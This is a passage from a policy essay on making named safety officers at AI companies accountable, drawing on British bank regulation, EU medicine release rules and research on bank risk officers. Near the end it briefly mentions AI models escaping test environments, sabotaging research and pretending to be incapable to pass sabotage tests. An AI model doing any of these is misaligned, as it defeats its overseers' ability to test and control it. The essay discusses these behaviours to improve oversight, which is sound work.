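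Carlos Abarca, the former chief information officer of the bank TSB, was the first manager to be penalised for breaking these conduct rules, according to the law firm Linklaters. In April 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which immediately began to fail. The disruption affected every branch, and normal service did not return until December. Abarca had told the board that the main supplier was ready, without making sure that TSB had obtained enough assurance from the supplier. The Bank of England fined him £81,620, after a 30% discount for settling, and TSB had already paid £48.65 million in fines.

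An AI safety officer would make much the same mistake by telling the board that a model's tests were complete based on the word of the team that ran them. Abarca's job came with a duty to take "reasonable steps", so the regulator did not need to show that he alone caused the failure or that he could have built a better system. It asked what a person in his position should have checked before giving his assurance.

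### Did behaviour improve?

The PRA surveyed 140 firms for its evaluation, and 120 replied. Among respondents, 94% of senior managers and 96% of firms said the regime had meaningfully improved behaviour across the industry. A smaller share of senior managers, 83%, said it had improved their own working practices and those of their immediate colleagues.

Reid objects in *Evaluating the outcomes of SMCR* that the sample was less than 10% of the 1,500 firms the PRA regulates. This objection is fairly weak, because 120 well-chosen firms can reveal a lot about 1,500. A bigger problem is that the firms were answering their own regulator, which is why the PRA advises caution. The PRA also cites a survey by the independent Banking Standards Board, in which the share of employees who agreed that senior leaders took responsibility, especially when things went wrong, rose from 58% in 2016 to 66% in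 2019. This is better evidence of a modest improvement, though the mix of employees surveyed changed over time and other reforms could have contributed.

Half the firms said the industry had become more averse to risk. That is harmful if banks refuse sensible loans, but at a company building potentially dangerous models, some extra caution may be the goal. Whether the caution helps depends on what people become cautious about. Some firms blamed uncertainty over what they were supposed to document, which suggests that managers were partly protecting their own records.

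In the survey, 83% of firms also said the regime had not made senior posts hard to fill, despite fears that personal liability would drive good candidates away. A few firms, however, had trouble recruiting heads of operations and chief risk officers. AI companies might find recruitment harder, since they would be hiring from a small group of researchers who have never worked under such rules.

The regulators' power to vet candidates is difficult to judge from outside. In the year to September 2020, firms submitted 1,360 applications for approval and withdrew 98. The PRA had never formally rejected one. Firms may have withdrawn some of the 98 after a regulator raised doubts, and others for unrelated reasons. A safety officer's influence over a launch is similarly hard to see, because a developer may change its plans after the officer objects or for unrelated reasons.

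### Few penalties

Regulators have rarely punished senior managers. The FCA's *Reference Case Number*, a reply to a freedom of information request, covers January 2022 to late 2024. In that period the FCA closed 30 investigations of senior managers under the regime, excluding two in which it dropped this part of the case. Of the 30, two ended in a fine or public censure and 28 with no formal action. Another 23 were still open.

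The law firm HSF Kramer (2024) put the share of cases closed without action at 93%, whereas the FCA's chief executive wanted only a third to end that way. The FCA's chair admitted that the regulator used to investigate almost everything that came in, so the low rate of penalties partly reflects weak cases. The FCA opened seven more investigations of senior managers, including three chief executives, between November 2024 and July 2025, according to the law firm Ashurst.

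A small number of penalties could mean either that the rules deter misconduct or that managers have little to fear, and the figures don't show which. But an investigation is unpleasant even when no penalty follows, and the PRA regards the regime mainly as a tool for supervision. Its staff ask a bank which manager is "on the hook" for fixing a problem, then put the request in writing. In a 2019 internal survey, about 70% of supervisors said the regime had helped them hold individuals to account. California could not easily copy this method, because SB 53 does not provide for supervisors who meet AI companies regularly.

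### Fewer names

Britain is now cutting the regime back. HM Treasury's *Reforming the Senior Managers & Certification Regime* (2026), published in April, sets a goal of halving the burden on firms while keeping individual accountability. The main target is certification, which requires firms to assess less senior staff every year and issue each a certificate. Several firms told the Treasury that the certificate had become a formality.

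In October the regulators proposed to end formal certification for about 139,000 people, according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulators Propose Ending Certification for About 139,000 People* (2026). For some senior roles, firms would notify the regulator of an appointment instead of asking for approval first. The FCA estimates that firms would save £229.9 million a year, but concedes that regulators might have less information and fewer ways to prevent harm. Law360's *FCA Senior Manager Reforms Could Open Door To Bad Apples* reports a similar warning from lawyers. The consultation closes on January 22, 2027.

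Under the reforms, senior managers would keep their personal duties, including managers whom a regulator would no longer approve in advance, so the reforms don't reject the idea of naming responsible people. If anything, they suggest naming only a few people who can make decisions. An AI law that required a certificate for every evaluator would probably produce mostly paperwork.

### Banks with powerful risk officers

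Unlike surveys of what managers think of a rule, studies of bank risk officers look at what happened to the banks. In *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk* (2013), Andrew Ellul and Vijay Yerramilli examined just over 70 large American bank holding companies. They scored the strength of each bank's risk management using measures such as whether it had a chief risk officer, whether that officer was among the five best-paid executives, how the officer's pay compared with the chief executive's, and how experienced and active the board's risk committee was.

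Banks that scored higher before the crisis had fewer bad loans during it, and their shares performed better. They also had lower tail risk, measured as the average fall in a bank's share price on the worst 5% of trading days in a year. From 1995 to 2010, a higher score in one year went with lower tail risk and higher profits in the next.

The pay measure is clever because a title costs a bank nothing. Colleagues probably have to listen to a risk officer who earns nearly as much as the chief executive. Jared Kaplan would score very well by this standard as Anthropic's RSO, but the index was built for officers whose main job is to control risk, not to direct research.

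Vincent Aebi, Gabriele Sabato and Markus Schmid found in *Risk Management, Corporate Governance, and Bank Performance in the Financial Crisis* (2012) that American banks whose risk officer reported directly to the board had better share returns and return on equity in 2007 and 2008 than banks whose risk officer reported to the chief executive or someone else. Ordinary measures of good governance, such as board independence, were mostly unrelated to performance or associated with worse performance.

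The case of Paul Moore, head of regulatory risk at the British bank HBOS, suggests why the reporting line could matter. HBOS needed a rescue in 2008. Moore told Parliament that he had lost his job several years earlier after warning that the bank was growing too fast for its controls. HBOS denied that this was the reason. Whichever account is true, an officer whom the chief executive can dismiss has to consider that a warning might lead to dismissal.

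Neither study proves that risk officers made banks safer. A cautious board might both avoid risky mortgages and hire a strong risk officer, and its bank would then do well in a crisis even if the officer never changed a decision. Ellul and Yerramilli partly dealt with this by comparing each bank with itself over time, which removes differences between banks that never change, such as long-standing conservatism. But this comparison can't separate the officer's effect from other changes made at the same time, such as when a new board arrives after a scare, cuts back on risky loans and promotes the risk officer in the same year.

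Financial performance is also a flawed measure of safety. Shareholders can lose a lot without any harm to the public, and a bank can profit from risks that fall on taxpayers. Fewer bad loans and lower tail risk are closer to what a safety officer is meant to achieve. On balance, the studies give a decent reason to pay risk officers well and let them report to the board, but they are a poor basis for predicting how much safer doing so would make an AI company.

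### A veto over every batch of medicine

The EU gives an individual much more direct power over medicines. Under Directive 2001/83, every manufacturer must have at least one Qualified Person, who has a relevant degree and practical experience of testing medicines. Before a batch goes on sale, this person must certify in a register that the factory made and checked it in line with the law and the product's marketing authorisation, the permission to sell it.

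If the Qualified Person refuses, the chief executive cannot lawfully release the batch. The manufacturer must also provide the facilities the Qualified Person needs, and tell the authorities immediately if it replaces that person unexpectedly. The duty to tell the authorities makes it harder to dismiss someone quietly just before a release, though it doesn't prevent the dismissal. It adds little burden, but no AI developer's officer is known to have this protection.

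The Qualified Person is usually employed by the manufacturer, which limits their independence. A company with several Qualified Persons could also ask a more agreeable one to review the batch. Belonging to a recognised profession helps them resist such pressure. They risk suspension if they sign a false certificate, and if they refuse, they still have qualifications that other manufacturers need. AI safety officers have no comparable licence.

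It is hard to measure how many bad batches these experts have stopped, because every EU manufacturer must have one and so there is no comparison group. American rules give the power to reject a batch to a company's quality control unit instead of a named individual, but the two systems differ in too many other ways to isolate the effect of naming someone.

The veto also depends on what the tests look for. In July 2018, European authorities began recalling blood-pressure medicines made with valsartan from a Chinese supplier after finding that it contained NDMA, a probable human carcinogen. The contamination seems to have started after the supplier changed its manufacturing process in 2012. Routine tests did not look for NDMA, so experts kept certifying contaminated batches that met the written specification. An AI safety officer would often face this problem, since new models can be dangerous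 in ways that nobody has written a test for.

### The moral crumple zone

A named person can also become a scapegoat. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how this happens with automated systems. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In a moral crumple zone, a human absorbs the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent, which protects the system and the organisation behind it.

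One of Elish's cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had sent the signal to close it. Operators took this to mean the valve had closed. Much of the early blame fell on the operators, who did make mistakes but had not designed the panel.

Elish was writing about people who work closely with machines, and an executive is usually in a stronger position than they are. At an AI company, junior staff are more likely to be made scapegoats. For example, blaming the Hugging Face incident on the on-call staff who let the evaluation continue would overlook the executives who had reportedly insisted on speed. But an officer who signs off on a model after reading an incomplete summary could end up in the same position as the operators at the plant.

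The best protection is to make people liable only for what they can control. American food law applies a rough version of this rule. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a company warehouse. He had delegated the cleaning, but he had the authority to make sure it was done. The court also recognised that officers could argue in their defence that they had been powerless to prevent a violation. The fine was $250, so the case is more useful for its principle than for its deterrent effect.

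Under this principle, an AI safety officer who must answer for a launch would also have the power to stop it, access to the original test results and enough staff to check them. If the officer refuses a launch and the chief executive overrides that refusal in writing, responsibility for the decision should pass to the chief executive. The officer would still be accountable for staying silent about a known danger.

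Britain's "reasonable steps" standard does some of this, but AI is making it harder to apply. Simmons & Simmons' *SMCR+ View* (2026) summarises the Mills Review, a report on AI in British retail finance. The review found that when a system acts on its own and people only monitor it, a manager may struggle to prove that anyone had meaningful control. No respondents wanted to abandon personal accountability, but they needed regulators to explain what reasonable steps would look like.

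### What AI developers lack

The British and European regimes have several supports that an AI company can't create by appointing someone.

| | British banks | EU medicines | Frontier AI developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who accepts the person | A regulator approves senior managers in advance, though some roles may soon need only notice | The law sets the qualifications | The company |
| What the person applies | Shared rules on capital, lending and conduct | A product specification and shared manufacturing rules | Mainly thresholds that the company wrote |
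| How failures come to light | Losses, unpaid loans and complaints | Failed tests, side effects and recalls | Tests and incidents, with no record of catastrophes to learn from |
| Who can punish the person | Regulators can fine or ban them | National authorities can suspend them | No AI regulator, though shareholders can occasionally sue under Delaware law |

Outside supervision is the easiest of these to add because it requires no scientific breakthrough. The EU's AI Office can already demand documents from developers, although it does not approve their safety officers. A law could require companies to register the officer's name, file a statement of responsibilities and report a dismissal within a few days. The register could be confidential.

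Agreed standards for AI models will take longer to develop. A Qualified Person compares a drug batch with a specification, but there is no equivalent specification for how well a model must resist misuse or how sure a developer must be that it won't sabotage research. An officer required to certify that a model is "safe" would probably either refuse every time or give a signature that means very little. It would be better to start by having the officer certify facts they can check, such as whether staff finished the planned tests and whether any reviewer objected.

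The most serious difference between AI and other industries is the lack of measurable failures. A bank's risk officer can compare forecasts with thousands of actual defaults, and soon learns if the forecasts are poor. If an AI safety officer approves ten models without a disaster, the reason may be that the safeguards worked, that the models were too weak to cause one, or luck. METR gave the weakness of current models as the main reason for its reassuring verdict on Anthropic in October. A company can get some of the missing evidence by counting near misses, such as models escaping their test environments, but only if staff report them honestly.

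### Borrowing from corporate risk management

Jonas Schuett, a researcher at GovAI, has made some of the most detailed proposals for bringing these structures to AI companies. His *Three Lines of Defense Against Risks from AI* (2023) adapts a model that many banks use. Researchers and product managers manage the risks they create, specialists in areas such as risk and compliance challenge how they do it, and internal auditors tell the board whether the arrangements work. These three lines closely resemble the EU Code's ownership, monitoring and assurance functions.

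Schuett argues in *Frontier AI Developers Need an Internal Audit Function* that auditors could find ineffective safety practices, give directors a more accurate picture of the risk and act as a contact for whistleblowers. He also admits that auditors slow things down, that executives can capture them, and that they are useful only if they can recognise bad practices. This last limit is especially important in AI because an auditor can easily confirm that a sabotage test took place, but may not notice that a clever model could have passed it by pretending to be incapable.

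*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, by Siméon Campos and colleagues at SaferAI (2025), proposes a way to set the missing standards. A developer would first decide how much risk it will tolerate, then translate that into paired measurements. For instance, if a model reaches a certain score on a hacking test, its safeguards must reach a matching score before work continues. An officer could then cite a specific rule instead of a general worry. The numbers are hard to choose because nobody knows exactly which test score corresponds to a given chance of catastrophe.

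Banks' experience is a warning against copying their organisation chart alone. Before the crisis, many banks already had risk officers and had adopted the three lines of defence model. The parliamentary commission that proposed Britain's senior managers regime concluded that the model had created "a wholly misplaced sense of security". Responsibilities had become blurred, and risk, compliance and audit staff lacked the status to challenge the people who brought in the money.
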